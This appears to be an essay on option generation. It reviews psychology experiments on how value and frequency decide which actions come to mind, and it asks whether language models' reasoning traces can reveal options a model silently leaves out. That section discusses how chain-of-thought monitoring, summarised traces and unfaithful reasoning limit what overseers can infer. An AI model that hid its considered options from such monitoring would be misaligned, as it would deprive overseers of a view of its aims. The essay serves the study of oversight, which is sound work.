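# Which options come to mind: how values shape the options people and language models consider

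## Choosing when nobody has listed the options

Option generation is the step in decision-making that produces possible courses of action, before anyone compares them. Psychologists and economists have studied in great detail how people compare options, but have paid much less attention to where the options come from. Option generation also matters for language models. Developers and safety researchers read the text a model writes while working toward an answer, partly to infer the model's goals. If an option never appears in that text, they cannot see the model accept or reject it.

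The psychologist Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, asks his readers to imagine that their car has broken down on the way to the airport. Some solutions come at once: call a friend, hail a taxi, find public transport. But the traveller could also bang on the car in the hope of fixing it, sell it in exchange for a ride, hijack the next car that drives by, or try to levitate. There is no end to such a list. What interests Phillips is that people do not seem to begin with everything that is technically possible and then cross out the useless and the wicked. They start from a handful. (Under time pressure people will often go further and call the hijacking impossible, which is the odder fact that his title refers to.)

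The traveller therefore settles on the taxi in two steps. Generation brings a few options to mind, and evaluation compares them: the taxi is faster than the bus, and the friend is cheaper than the taxi. The options that come to mind make up the *consideration set*. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues credit this term to Howard and Sheth (1969). The set has to be small because estimating and comparing values takes time, as Morris and colleagues point out, and the traveller has little time before the flight.

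People and other reasoners must come up with a short list of options without first evaluating every possible action, however quickly. Smaldino and Richerson (2012) explain why in *The Origins of Options*. The list of ineffective actions is practically infinite, so nobody could finish eliminating them, and even marking an action as irrelevant requires considering it. They connect this difficulty with the "frame problem", an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how a reasoner with limited time can attend only to what is relevant.

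So a traveller who doesn't hijack a car may have thought of it, pictured the other driver and the police, and dropped the idea, or may never have thought of it at all. Either way the traveller takes a taxi, and a bystander would see no difference. Smaldino and Richerson make the same point about a customer who walks into a restaurant. The customer could rob it, but most people don't consider this because they have a general commitment to obeying the law. A young man with poor job prospects and some skill with a gun may consider it and start assessing his chances. Circumstances can also bring an option to mind. Hardly anyone thinks of punching the waiter, but a jealous man will if the waiter has recently stolen his girlfriend. If he decides against it, he has evaluated the option and rejected it.

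It is harder to say why hijacking doesn't come to the traveller's mind, because it is both very unusual and very wrong. A *descriptive norm* concerns what is usual or frequent, and a *prescriptive norm* concerns what people regard as good or ideal. Hailing a taxi fits both norms and hijacking fits neither, so the example cannot show which norm matters. The two can differ in other cases. *Behavioral contagion on social media*, which uses the term "injunctive norm" for beliefs about what others approve of, gives the example of organ donation, which many people think noble but far fewer sign up for. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) conclude from a review of the cognitive sciences that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable, so an account of which options come to mind needs both norms.

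### What counts as an option

"Option" can mean something a person could do or something that has occurred to them, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, found researchers using the word in at least four ways. Some counted any statement relevant to a goal as an option, including a police officer's thought that a suspect has a gun. Others meant a bundle of smaller actions (such as making dinner), a permitted move in chess, or a particular way of throwing a basketball.

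Kalis and colleagues propose instead that options are "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". Because an option is a representation, it can be mistaken. Someone who plans to see the *Night Watch* at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has generated an option, even though it has no chance of success. A bus stop round the corner is not an option for a traveller who doesn't know about it, even though she could use it. Because an option must also be a candidate for action, idle imagining does not count. The traveller may enjoy imagining that she could levitate over the traffic without considering whether to do it. But a candidate need not be conscious, since an action can be a contender without the person explicitly thinking that she could do it.

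This also separates options from goals and plans, even when their content is the same. "Start exercising daily" could be any of the three. A goal is something a person already intends, at least provisionally, to bring about, and a plan involves some commitment to carrying it out. An option requires neither intention nor commitment, and the traveller who thinks of ringing her sister has not yet decided to do it.

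A sceptic could reply that option generation is then only a new label for memory, perception and problem-solving, which psychologists already study. Kalis and colleagues concede much of this, since they doubt that option generation is a separate psychological process and think it relies heavily on memory retrieval. But they claim that these processes have a particular role in decisions, supplying candidate options, and that studying memory in general may not reveal how it does this. This modest claim seems right, but it rests on conceptual analysis, and they acknowledge that their definitions do not come from empirical findings. In an otherwise friendly reply, *Option generation in decision-making research*, Kolodny (2013) objects that they explain what option generation is but not how options are generated. He asks for computational models that would make the hidden assumptions explicit.

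### Why research on choice missed the first step

Researchers have neglected how people generate options because the traditional experiment supplies them. Kalis and colleagues observe that participants are given a row of buttons to press, or a set of objects or rewards to pick from. Smaldino and Richerson trace this habit to economics, where decision theory and game theory deal with actors whose possible actions are finite in number and completely known. Giving every participant the same options lets the experimenter attribute differences in choice to differences in evaluation, but it means that participants don't have to come up with options themselves. If the stranded traveller were given buttons for "taxi", "bus" and "hijack a car", she would almost certainly press one of the first two. The experimenter would learn that she prefers a taxi or bus to hijacking a car, but not whether hijacking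 one would have occurred to her at the roadside.

Theories of search do not fill the gap either. They describe someone who looks at options one at a time and must decide whether to settle for the best so far or keep looking. Smaldino and Richerson object that such theories assume the searcher already knows how to search. For example, the theories do not explain how a mouse that has rejected one nest site chooses where to look next.

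Even the small literature on option generation has mostly studied chess problems, sports and police work, where the situation limits what anyone could propose. Kalis and colleagues attribute this to the wish for experimental control. They place such tasks at one end of a continuum and an unexpectedly free day at the other, when a person has to work out what she wants as well as what she could do. The breakdown is closer to the chess problem because the traveller knows she wants to reach the airport, but unlike a chess player, she has no set of rules defining her possible moves.

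Which options come to mind matters because even careful evaluation is limited to them. "If you do not see that a certain actual possibility is an option," Kalis and colleagues write, you can never act on it. A review of memory and food choice, *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, applies the same reasoning to a diner who orders a drink without looking at the menu. The diner first builds a set of drinks from memory and then chooses from that set, so he can't choose a drink he fails to recall, however much he would have enjoyed it.

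### How a language model produces text

A user can ask a language model what the traveller should do, and developers increasingly let such models take actions themselves. Understanding where a model's options could come from requires knowing how it generates text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The model reads the text so far and gives a probability for every token that might follow. In the book's example, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model now gives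 "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here c is the prompt and the w's are the tokens that follow. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Now suppose the model is answering the stranded traveller and has written "You could". The next word is likely to be "call" or "take", but "hijack" has some probability too. If that probability is one in a hundred thousand, the program will pick "hijack" at that point about once in a hundred thousand runs. In the other runs, the answer continues with a word like "call" or "take", and every later token depends on a text that doesn't mention hijacking.

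A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "hijack". That probability is how likely the word is to come next, and by itself it doesn't show that the model has considered hijacking as an option, which would require representing the act as something it might do.

Training a model to make this kind of prediction on enormous quantities of text produces a *base model*, which writes fluently but often doesn't do what it is asked. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. *Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and they divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. In preference alignment,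 people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the chosen response and less likely to give the rejected one. In one of their examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the chosen response declines while the rejected one starts explaining how to fake expense reports. The last stage uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

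That last stage matters most for *reasoning models*. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers train these models to think at length before they answer. The model writes its thinking as text, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, using the same loop that produces everything else it writes. When a model acts as an agent, the trace alternates with actions such as web searches, and the results of each action are added to the text that the next token depends on.

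### What a trace can weigh

A trace may well contain evaluation. The model can write that a taxi costs more than a bus but will arrive in time, and that sentence can influence its recommendation. However, the trace can't contain the thought that hijacking a car would be quick but wrong unless words for hijacking get into it. Those words can come from the prompt, the results of an action, or the model's own sampling. A user who asks "Should I take a taxi or hijack a car?" has listed the options, as the experimenter with the buttons did. When the user asks only how to reach the airport, the model can weigh hijacking in the trace only if it brings up the idea itself.

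Post-training changes the probabilities on which this depends. If a person compared two responses to the traveller, one that listed hijacking among her alternatives and one that left it out, they would presumably choose the second. Training on that choice makes text that mentions hijacking less likely. Over many such comparisons, a model might learn to bring up bad options and argue against them, or it might learn not to bring them up. The second outcome is called *silent filtering* here. It is a learned tendency, shaped by value, not to generate some options, so that no explicit evaluation rejects them. The mechanism is plausible given how the training works, but this is an inference. Preference alignment scores responses, and researchers would have to measure how far its effects reach into the trace that precedes a response.

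Language models pose a further problem with no exact parallel at the roadside, because a reader may not see every option a model considered. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes reading a model's chain of thought as a key tool for oversight, yet the trace is an output of the model's computation and need not record all of it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, therefore distinguish whether a trace is visible from whether it reflects what happens inside the model. Often the reader doesn't have the trace itself. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic can return the raw text, a summary or neither. If hijacking doesn't appear in what a reader sees, the summary may have dropped it, or the model may have represented it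 internally without writing it down, among other possibilities.

Two questions remain open. The first is whether trained models filter out options before explicitly evaluating any, as people seem to, and if so, whether an option is left out because it is rare or because it is bad. The second is what a reader can infer from an option's absence. A trace about the broken-down car might sensibly compare taxis and buses and never mention hijacking. If the model filters options before it starts writing, it is unclear whether the reader could conclude from this omission that the model has good aims, or even that it has no bad ones.

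## How value and frequency decide what people think of

Phillips and colleagues also suggest that people think by default of actions that are both likely and generally valuable because those are the actions most often worth considering in a decision. They argue that the same bias appears wherever people think about what someone could do, including in causal reasoning, conversation and moral judgment. They suggest that everyday thought about possibility may be less about possible worlds than about "practical worlds", which contain the actions typically worth considering (quoted in a University of Cambridge discussion of their review).

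The word "generally" makes the theory testable. A taxi has usually been a good way to reach an airport, so it should come to a traveller's mind even if she knows that the drivers are on strike today. It should not come to mind if people search only for options that suit the present situation. Experimenters have therefore looked for cases where people think of options that are usually useful but don't help in the current situation. They have also had to separate the effects of frequency and value, which usually go together because people repeat what works.

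### Between the average and the ideal

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, studied amounts instead of actions, because researchers can ask people separately about the average and the ideal amount. They listed 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television watched in a day. One group of 100 people estimated either averages or ideals for a random half of the list. Another 100 typed the first number that came to mind, within five seconds if they could. For television, the mean estimate of the average was 3.38 hours, the mean ideal was 1.63, and the number that came to mind was 2.87.

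For 26 of the 40 quantities, the first number people thought of fell between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance. The average was the stronger predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.77 against 0.18 for the ideal (both on a logarithmic scale). For some quantities, the first number fell outside that range. When asked how many drinks a "frat bro" consumes in a weekend, people thought of 15.64, above both the estimated average of 11.12 and the ideal of 6.63.

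Bear and colleagues invented a hobby, "flubbing", so that participants would have no prior beliefs about it, as they do about television and drinking. They showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, one person at a time, with a health grade from A+ to D- beside each number. Half the participants read that flubbing for more than a few minutes a week is dangerous, and the other half read that the more people flub, the healthier they are. The researchers then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 33.78 when flubbing was described as unhealthy and 60.47 when it was described as healthy. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed in the same direction but by much less, at 40.77 and 49.48.

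Because the experimenters had set both the frequencies and the grades, they could also ask how the mind combines them. Frequency and goodness might each add something to an amount's chance of coming to mind. Or the chance might depend on their product:

chance of thinking of x ∝ frequency of x × goodness of x

Take the condition in which most amounts lay around 45 minutes (with a standard deviation of 15) and flubbing was unhealthy. Bear and colleagues estimated from the answers how steeply goodness fell as the minutes went up. With their estimates, a small constant left out, and frequency expressed relative to 45 minutes, four amounts compare like this:

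| Minutes | Frequency | Goodness | Product | Share of thoughts if multiplied | Share if added with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 11% | 27% |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 51% | 27% |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 29% | 29% |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 9% | 17% |

Thirty minutes has the largest product of frequency and healthiness, though it is neither the most common amount nor the healthiest. Ten minutes is perfectly healthy, but hardly anyone does it, so multiplying the two values makes it unlikely to come to mind, while adding them would give it the same score as thirty. The product fitted the participants' answers far better than a weighted sum did, even though the sum had two extra adjustable parameters.

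Bear and colleagues tested another 101 people to see whether any extra information about flubbing would have shifted the answers. Some read how healthy each amount was, and others read the altitude at which each person had flubbed. The first number to come to mind averaged 34.59 with the health information and 41.16 with the altitudes (p = 0.038). The altitude group's answers did not differ reliably from the estimated average.

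These participants named a number after reading a hundred of them. They weren't deciding how long to flub, so applying the product of value and frequency to actions is an extrapolation. If it does apply, hijacking should almost never occur to the traveller, because its value and frequency are both close to zero. Dodging the fare on the airport train is wrong but fairly common, so it should occur to her now and then.

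### Two kinds of value

The product of frequency and goodness describes which actions come to mind, but it doesn't explain how people could favour good actions without evaluating them all first. Morris and colleagues argue that people did much of the evaluating on earlier occasions and kept the results.

A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good an action has generally been. Someone who has enjoyed steak on many evenings can consult the estimate "steak is good" at almost no cost, but it takes no account of the fact that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. The *context-specific value* does take account of it, because the cook works it out at the time of decision from what she knows about the guest, and this takes effort. Researchers who study learning from reward had usually treated the two kinds of value as rivals for control of behavior. Morris and colleagues give each a separate job:

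1. A person faces N possible actions and has a cached value for each.
2. K of the actions come to mind. The higher an action's cached value, the more likely it is to be among them.
3. She works out the context-specific value of each of the K actions.
4. She picks one of the K according to its context-specific value.

An action's *inclusion probability* is the chance that it is among the K on a given occasion. An action with a poor record can be left out even when it would be a good choice today. Suppose traffic is at a standstill and the traveller's car has stopped beside a row of hire bicycles. Cycling might now be the fastest way to the airport, but it has generally been a poor way to catch a plane, so she may not think of it.

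Morris and colleagues used a simulation to find out when such misses are worth the time saved. Their simulated agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up cached values takes no time, evaluating one action in context takes 1 unit, and performing an action takes 25. The agent keeps choosing and acting until its time runs out.

With K = 1 the agent has nothing to compare, so it skips evaluation and takes the action with the highest cached value. It can act 1,025 ÷ 25 = 41 times. With K = 5 each decision uses 5 + 25 = 30 units, so the agent can act about 34 times. With K = 1,000 it uses 1,000 units on evaluation and 25 on the action, so it finds the best action there is but can perform it only once.

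How much each act earns depends on how well cached values predict context-specific ones. Morris and colleagues drew both from normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried correlations of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 between them. At a correlation of 0.5, the action with the highest cached value earns about 1.62 on average, the best of the five with the highest cached values earns about 2.45, and the best of all 1,000 earns about 3.24. Multiplying these averages by the number of acts gives a total of roughly 66 when the agent considers one action, 83 when it considers five, and 3 when it considers all 1,000. Considering five actions instead of one increases the average earned per act by about half and reduces the number of acts by only a sixth.

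In the published simulation, the best set sizes ranged from 2 to 12 for the three correlations below 1. At a correlation of 1, current values never differ from past ones, so pure habit was best. Habit was also best when acting was quick and cached values were fairly accurate, because the agent gained more from acting often than from choosing well. Evaluating every action was never best, but it came close when there were only 20 possible actions and each took a long time to perform. This fits the common advice to think hard about big decisions with few alternatives.

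The simulation shows that the procedure would be efficient, which gives some reason to expect it in people but is no evidence that they use it. It also simplifies the second step. The simulated agent always takes the K actions with the highest cached values, so an action's inclusion probability is either 1 or 0. An earlier version of the model, which Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, set out, draws the candidates at random with a bias toward value. The chance of drawing action i from the pool is

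P(i) = exp(β × Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the cached value of action i and the sum runs over all the actions in the pool. The number β determines how much value matters. At β = 0 every action has the same chance, and as β rises the draws concentrate on the best ones. No action ever has a chance of exactly zero. On this version a terrible option is improbable, and it will turn up occasionally if the person faces the decision often enough.

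Phillips and colleagues fitted the formula to the choices of 205 people, who first learned point values for 14 nouns and then had to name nouns that met an unrelated demand, such as containing many vertical lines. The point values influenced which words people considered, but they accounted for only 17% of the weighting on average and had little influence on about half the participants. The rest of the weighting depended on the demand itself, probably through rough cues such as word length.

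### Nine experiments on what comes to mind

An action's cached value and its context-specific value are usually similar, so testing which one brings options to mind requires a situation where they differ. In their first study, Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

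Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below it. Of the foods that people finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and 3% were below it. People seem to have thought of foods they liked and then picked one they could eat.

The nine studies had 3,972 participants after exclusions. The last column of the table gives standardized regression coefficients for the influence of general or past value on what came to mind. Studies 1 to 3 used a different kind of regression, so their coefficients are not comparable with those of the other studies.

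| Study | People | Task | Effect on what came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | Dinner after dental surgery | 0.47 (suitability: 0.16) |
| 2 | 90 | Dinner for a friend on crutches who has similar restrictions | 0.57 (suitability: 0.17) |
| 3 | 105 | Study 1, with ratings of how often people eat each food | 0.34 (suitability: 0.10; frequency: 0.12) |
| 4 | 324 | Months worth 1 to 12 points, then an unrelated question about months | 0.23 |
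| 5 | 373 | Repeat of Study 4 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 326 | Study 4, with some months differing only in how often people had chosen them | 0.28 (frequency: 0.12, not significant) |
| 7 | 1,787 | Months that gained points or lost them | Gains: 0.15; losses: 0.03, not significant |
| 8 | 387 | The meal one would most or least want | 3.8, for liked foods intruding more than disliked ones |
| 9 | 395 | The best or worst month from the training | 0.57, for good months intruding more than bad ones |

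In the food studies, Morris and colleagues could not list the foods that a participant failed to think of, so they had to infer each food's chance of coming to mind from the foods that did. The inference assumes that people's possible dinners include as many below-average foods as above-average ones. If people instead know more dishes that they like, their lists would contain mostly liked dishes even if cached value had no effect.

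Study 4 used the months of the year, a set of only twelve options. Each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random for each participant, and people learned these values over 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The points were irrelevant to this question, as the instructions stressed. Finally, participants went through the months one by one and marked those that had come to mind.

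Months with a good record came to mind more often. Going by the published coefficient, the odds of thinking of the twelve-point month were about 42% higher than for the one-point month. In Study 5, which was preregistered, the figure was about 26%. This effect is modest, in line with the 17% weighting from the nouns. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable influence on whether people chose it, but each step up in rank by third letter multiplied the odds that they chose it by about ten. The worst months also came to mind a little more often than middling ones, so a bad record can make an option memorable.

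Frequency had less effect here than in the flubbing experiment. In Study 3, foods that people ate often had some advantage, but a much smaller one than foods they liked, and in Study 6 the number of times someone had chosen a month made no clear difference. But Bear and colleagues varied how common an amount was in a population, while Morris and colleagues looked at how often the participant had made a particular choice. Morris and colleagues' participants were also trying to solve a problem, unlike those in the flubbing experiment. Value may matter more when people have something to decide. No single experiment has compared the two situations, however, and it remains uncertain how far the "likely" part of the 2019 theory applies to decisions.

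Study 7 tested whether good options come to mind because they are good or because they are extreme. In the earlier month studies, the best month was also the one whose points were furthest from zero. In Study 7, half of the participants saw every month lose between 1 and 12 points, so the most extreme month was the worst one. When months gained points, the good ones came to mind more often, as before. When months lost points, value had no detectable effect in either direction. Neither extremity alone nor a simple preference for better options predicts this result, since the worst months would come to mind most often under the first and the months with the smallest losses under the second.

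Morris and colleagues suggest that both tendencies may be at work and cancel each other out among losses, or that only values learned from gains affect what comes to mind. The difference between the gain and loss groups was too small to be clear (p = 0.09), so the missing effect could also be partly chance. Kominsky and Knobe found a similar asymmetry when they told children which versions of a fictional tool were better or worse. Learning which tools were good changed the one children named first, but learning only which were bad did not. Both results fit the idea that a good record makes an option more likely to come to mind. They give little support to the idea that a bad record makes an option less likely to come to mind, which would seem to be needed to explain why people don't think of hijacking cars.

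In Study 8, some participants named the dinner they would most want someone to cook for them, and others named the dinner they would least want. Disliked foods were the useful ones for the second group to consider. Yet liked foods came to mind over six times as readily when people searched for the worst dinner as disliked foods did when people searched for the best. Morris and colleagues take this to show that cached value is more than a label people can search by. If it were only a label, people could search for low values as easily as high ones, just as a car buyer can look for cars under $20,000 as easily as cars over it. But people apparently cannot reverse their tendency to think of what they generally like. The worry that people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike applies here too. Study 9 avoids this problem because participants named the best or worst month instead,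 and good months did come to mind more in the search for the worst than bad months did in the search for the best. But the data came from two separate collections, only one of which gave a significant result, and Morris and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

All nine studies depend on people reporting afterwards what had come to mind. Morris and colleagues chose this method to avoid disturbing the decision, and tested it in a pilot with 599 people. Participants reported 3.7 foods on average, which agrees with earlier research on consumers, and those with more time to decide reported more. So the reports are not arbitrary, but they could still be biased in the direction the theory predicts if people remember thinking of a favourite dish more easily than thinking of a dull one.

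### When it pays to think about bad options

A bias toward good options can be a poor guide. Before a delicate conversation, for example, it can be wise to think first about what not to say. *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve* (Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger, 2024) gives this example and tests whether people can drop the bias when they need to.

Participants had five seconds to study an incomplete block puzzle and six loose pieces. Larger pieces would earn more points if they fitted, but participants had to rotate a piece mentally to find out whether it did. Some participants then reported which pieces they had thought about. Others had to pick the better of two pieces as quickly as they could. This avoids the weakness of self-report, because someone who has already rotated both pieces should answer sooner.

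In the basic puzzle, people prioritized the promising pieces. They took 2.56 seconds to choose between two high-value pieces and 5.20 seconds to choose between two low-value ones. They were still faster with high-value pieces when the scoring changed to make small pieces valuable (2.37 seconds versus 3.99). With pieces they had not seen before, people were slower to choose between high-value pieces, so the faster choices came from what they had thought about during the five seconds.

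Ongchoco and colleagues then hid a "snake" in the puzzle. One of four small pieces would lose the participant 10 points, and participants did not know which pieces they would later have to choose between. In a mathematical model of the task, which treats each act of thinking as a move with a penalty, the best strategy was to look for the snake first. To test whether people did this, the researchers secretly made every small piece a snake for half the participants and none of them a snake for the other half. If people looked for the snake first, the first group would find one immediately and move on to the valuable pieces, while the second would keep searching. When both groups had to choose between two valuable pieces, the first took 2.11 seconds and the second 2.89, as one would expect if people had started with the bad options. In another experiment, the same people did both kinds of puzzle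 and shifted their attention when the problem changed, although those who favoured good pieces in the first puzzle still tended to favour them in the second.

This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that liked foods came to mind even when people were searching for the worst meal. Ongchoco and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, people have strong cached values for food but none for puzzle pieces they have never seen, so nothing may have drawn them toward the good pieces. Second, the experiments may concern different steps. An inflexible process can bring options to mind, while a more flexible one determines which options a person simulates in detail.

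The second explanation seems stronger, because all six pieces were on the screen and people didn't have to generate them. The experiment measured which of the available options people evaluated, so it leaves the theory of option generation largely unaffected. It is some evidence against cached value being the only source of the bias, because people also favoured the promising pieces in the basic puzzle, where they could only estimate value on the spot from size. Ongchoco and colleagues did not vary time pressure, and they think people in a great hurry may always fall back on good options.

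### Lions, warthogs and crimes

Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, raise a more basic objection. They suggest that people asked to think of a crime come up with murder sooner than jaywalking, even though jaywalking is less bad. Jaywalking is also far more common, so neither value nor frequency can be the general rule. On their account, people search a category by whichever features matter most for that category. How much people like a thing matters a lot for dinners but little for crimes.

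Mills and Phillips tested this on seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs, vegetables and chain restaurants. One group of people listed the members that came to mind. A second group compared pairs of members, such as a panther and an owl, which gave the researchers a set of features that people use to tell members apart. A third group rated how well each feature described each member. A fourth had 30 seconds to list as many members as possible with a given feature, and the researchers used the speed and number of answers to measure the feature's relevance. Features that were easier to search by tended to better predict which members had come to mind in the first group, with a correlation of 0.607 across all the categories. The correlation ranged from 0.278 for jobs to 0.911 for chain restaurants.

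People readily thought of striking or dangerous zoo animals, but not quiet ones. The same tendency may explain the frat bro's 15.64 drinks, since heavy drinking is central to the stereotype, whatever the average and ideal amounts are.

People can list animals without making a decision, or name murder as a crime without considering whether to commit one. In the terms used for the traveller, murder has come to mind without becoming an option. The crimes example was also an intuition, as crimes were not among the seven categories. The later journal article, *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (Mills and Phillips, 2023), applies the idea directly to decisions, treating option generation as one use of a general mechanism for calling things to mind. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes the relevant experiment, in which participants imagined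 taking children who were frightened of large animals to the zoo, with time to see only one animal. Large, striking, dangerous animals still came to mind first, and the participants then chose something cute.

That result resembles the one for the dental-surgery dinner, and cached value can explain it equally well. Lions are generally among the best things to see at a zoo, so a stored estimate of their value that doesn't depend on the present company would bring them to mind. Mills and Phillips come close to granting this when they suggest that features become relevant because it was useful in the past to know about them. For decisions, then, their theory often makes the same predictions as that of Morris and colleagues, and value is one relevant feature among several. The theories differ most when an option is bad in a way that is central to how people think about it. For example, someone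 who asks herself how to reach the airport may never think of hijacking a car, but it may be the first thing she says if a friend asks her to name a crime that involves cars.

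## When people treat immoral actions as impossible

Psychologists can't find out whether hijacking a car would occur to a stranded traveller by asking her, because the question would put the idea into her head. Phillips and Cushman (2017) therefore used an indirect method in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. They suspected that people have a quick, implicit sense of what is possible in a situation, which can differ from what they would say after thinking, and that hurried answers would reveal it.

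Their participants read short stories about people with a problem, including the stranded traveller, whom Phillips (2017) calls Josh in a blog post about the study. Participants judged whether it would be possible for him to do various things. Some were ordinary, like hailing a taxi. Others were improbable (fixing the car by banging on it), physically impossible (teleporting to the airport), irrational (selling the car for a ride) or immoral (sneaking onto public transport). The stories included 144 such events in total. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half could take as long as they liked.

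People rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible when they had time to reflect, but they did so almost 40% of the time when hurried, according to Phillips. Time pressure had a larger effect on judgments about immoral actions than on judgments about irrational ones, and it made no real difference to judgments about ordinary actions. An answer given without reflection is called a *default possibility judgment*. When the action was immoral or irrational, more than half of these default judgments were still that it was possible.

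Random key-pressing alone doesn't seem to explain why people in a hurry called immoral actions impossible. If a share *g* of their answers were coin tosses and the rest matched what people think on reflection, they would call about *g*/2 of the immoral actions impossible, so a figure of 40% would require *g* to be about 80%. But then they would also have called about 40% of the ordinary actions impossible, and they didn't. A sceptic could still say that people guess more often about actions that take longer to judge, and sneaking onto a bus may take longer to judge than hailing a taxi.

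Phillips and Cushman also asked what the people in the stories could, might or may do. Given time, participants distinguish such questions from moral ones. For example, Josh could sneak onto a bus, but he ought not to. When participants had to hurry, their answers to all of these questions moved closer to their answers about what someone ought to do, according to the summary in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* (Acierno, Mischel and Phillips, 2022).

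Another of the 2017 studies examined judgments that don't mention possibility, such as whether someone was forced to act as he did. To decide whether Josh was forced to take a taxi, people have to consider what else he could have done. If sneaking onto a bus doesn't count as an option, he has fewer alternatives and seems more forced. Phillips reports that such judgments matched what people consider possible when they answer quickly, not what they consider possible after reflection. This suggests that people rely on their quick sense of what is possible even when nobody asks them about possibility.

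In a 2017 Harvard University article, Cushman says that, practically speaking, "you shouldn't be doing immoral or irrational things", so it makes sense to call them all impossible. His explanation resembles the later idea of "practical worlds".

### The cake with nuts in it

Acierno and colleagues enlarged the set to 240 actions in 12 scenarios and asked mainly about morality. In one scenario, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realizes just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She might serve ice cream instead (ordinary), discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational), zap the nuts from the cake (impossible) or lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral). Each scenario had four actions of each kind.

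Each of the 584 participants answered one of five questions about the actions: whether it would be morally acceptable, whether people should allow it, whether they would approve of it, whether it would be okay, or whether someone should do it. Some participants had 1.55 seconds for each answer, and others could reflect. For every action, the researchers calculated the proportion of people who said yes to each question. They then took two questions at a time, such as "acceptable" and "should", and calculated how closely their proportions matched across the 48 immoral actions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the proportions rose and fell together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one didn't help predict the other.

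The average correlation over the ten pairs of questions was 0.83 when people hurried and 0.23 when they reflected. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, roughly 69% and 5% here. Knowing which immoral actions hurried people found acceptable would therefore let someone predict fairly well which ones they would say a person should do, but the same prediction would be nearly useless for people who had reflected. On reflection, answers diverged most between questions with plainly different meanings, like "acceptable" and "should". A small lie may be acceptable without being something anyone should tell, but people seem to need more than a second and a half to apply that distinction.

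Hurried people were harsher about improbable, irrational and impossible actions, but not, on average, about immoral ones. For instance, they were more inclined to deny that things like discovering a nut-free cake in the house would be okay, even though that seems harmless. Acierno and colleagues explain this by the principle that "ought" implies "can". If an action doesn't seem possible to people, it doesn't seem like something Emily should do either.

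To check this, they asked another 192 people whether the same actions were possible. As in 2017, immoral and irrational actions seemed less possible to people in a hurry. The hurried moral judgments also matched the hurried possibility judgments more closely (correlations from 0.68 to 0.80) than the reflective moral judgments did (0.53 to 0.71).

Acierno and colleagues consider whether time pressure just made people answer at random or say "no" more often. Random answers would have weakened the correlations, but they became stronger. A general tendency to say "no" would lower all the scores without changing which actions score higher than others, so it shouldn't affect the correlations. But this holds only if the tendency is equally strong for every action. If people mostly say "no" to actions that are long or odd to read, the same actions will score low on every question, and the correlations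 will rise for a reason that has little to do with morality or possibility. Guessing may also have affected the possibility answers. Under time pressure, physically impossible actions seemed *more* possible and immoral ones less so, and guessing would shift both in those directions.

People in a hurry might reject lying about the cake because it is unusual rather than because it is wrong. Before the main studies, 240 other people rated the immoral actions as almost as improbable as the actions written to be improbable (the difference was not significant, p = 0.07).

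### Children's answers and killing in war

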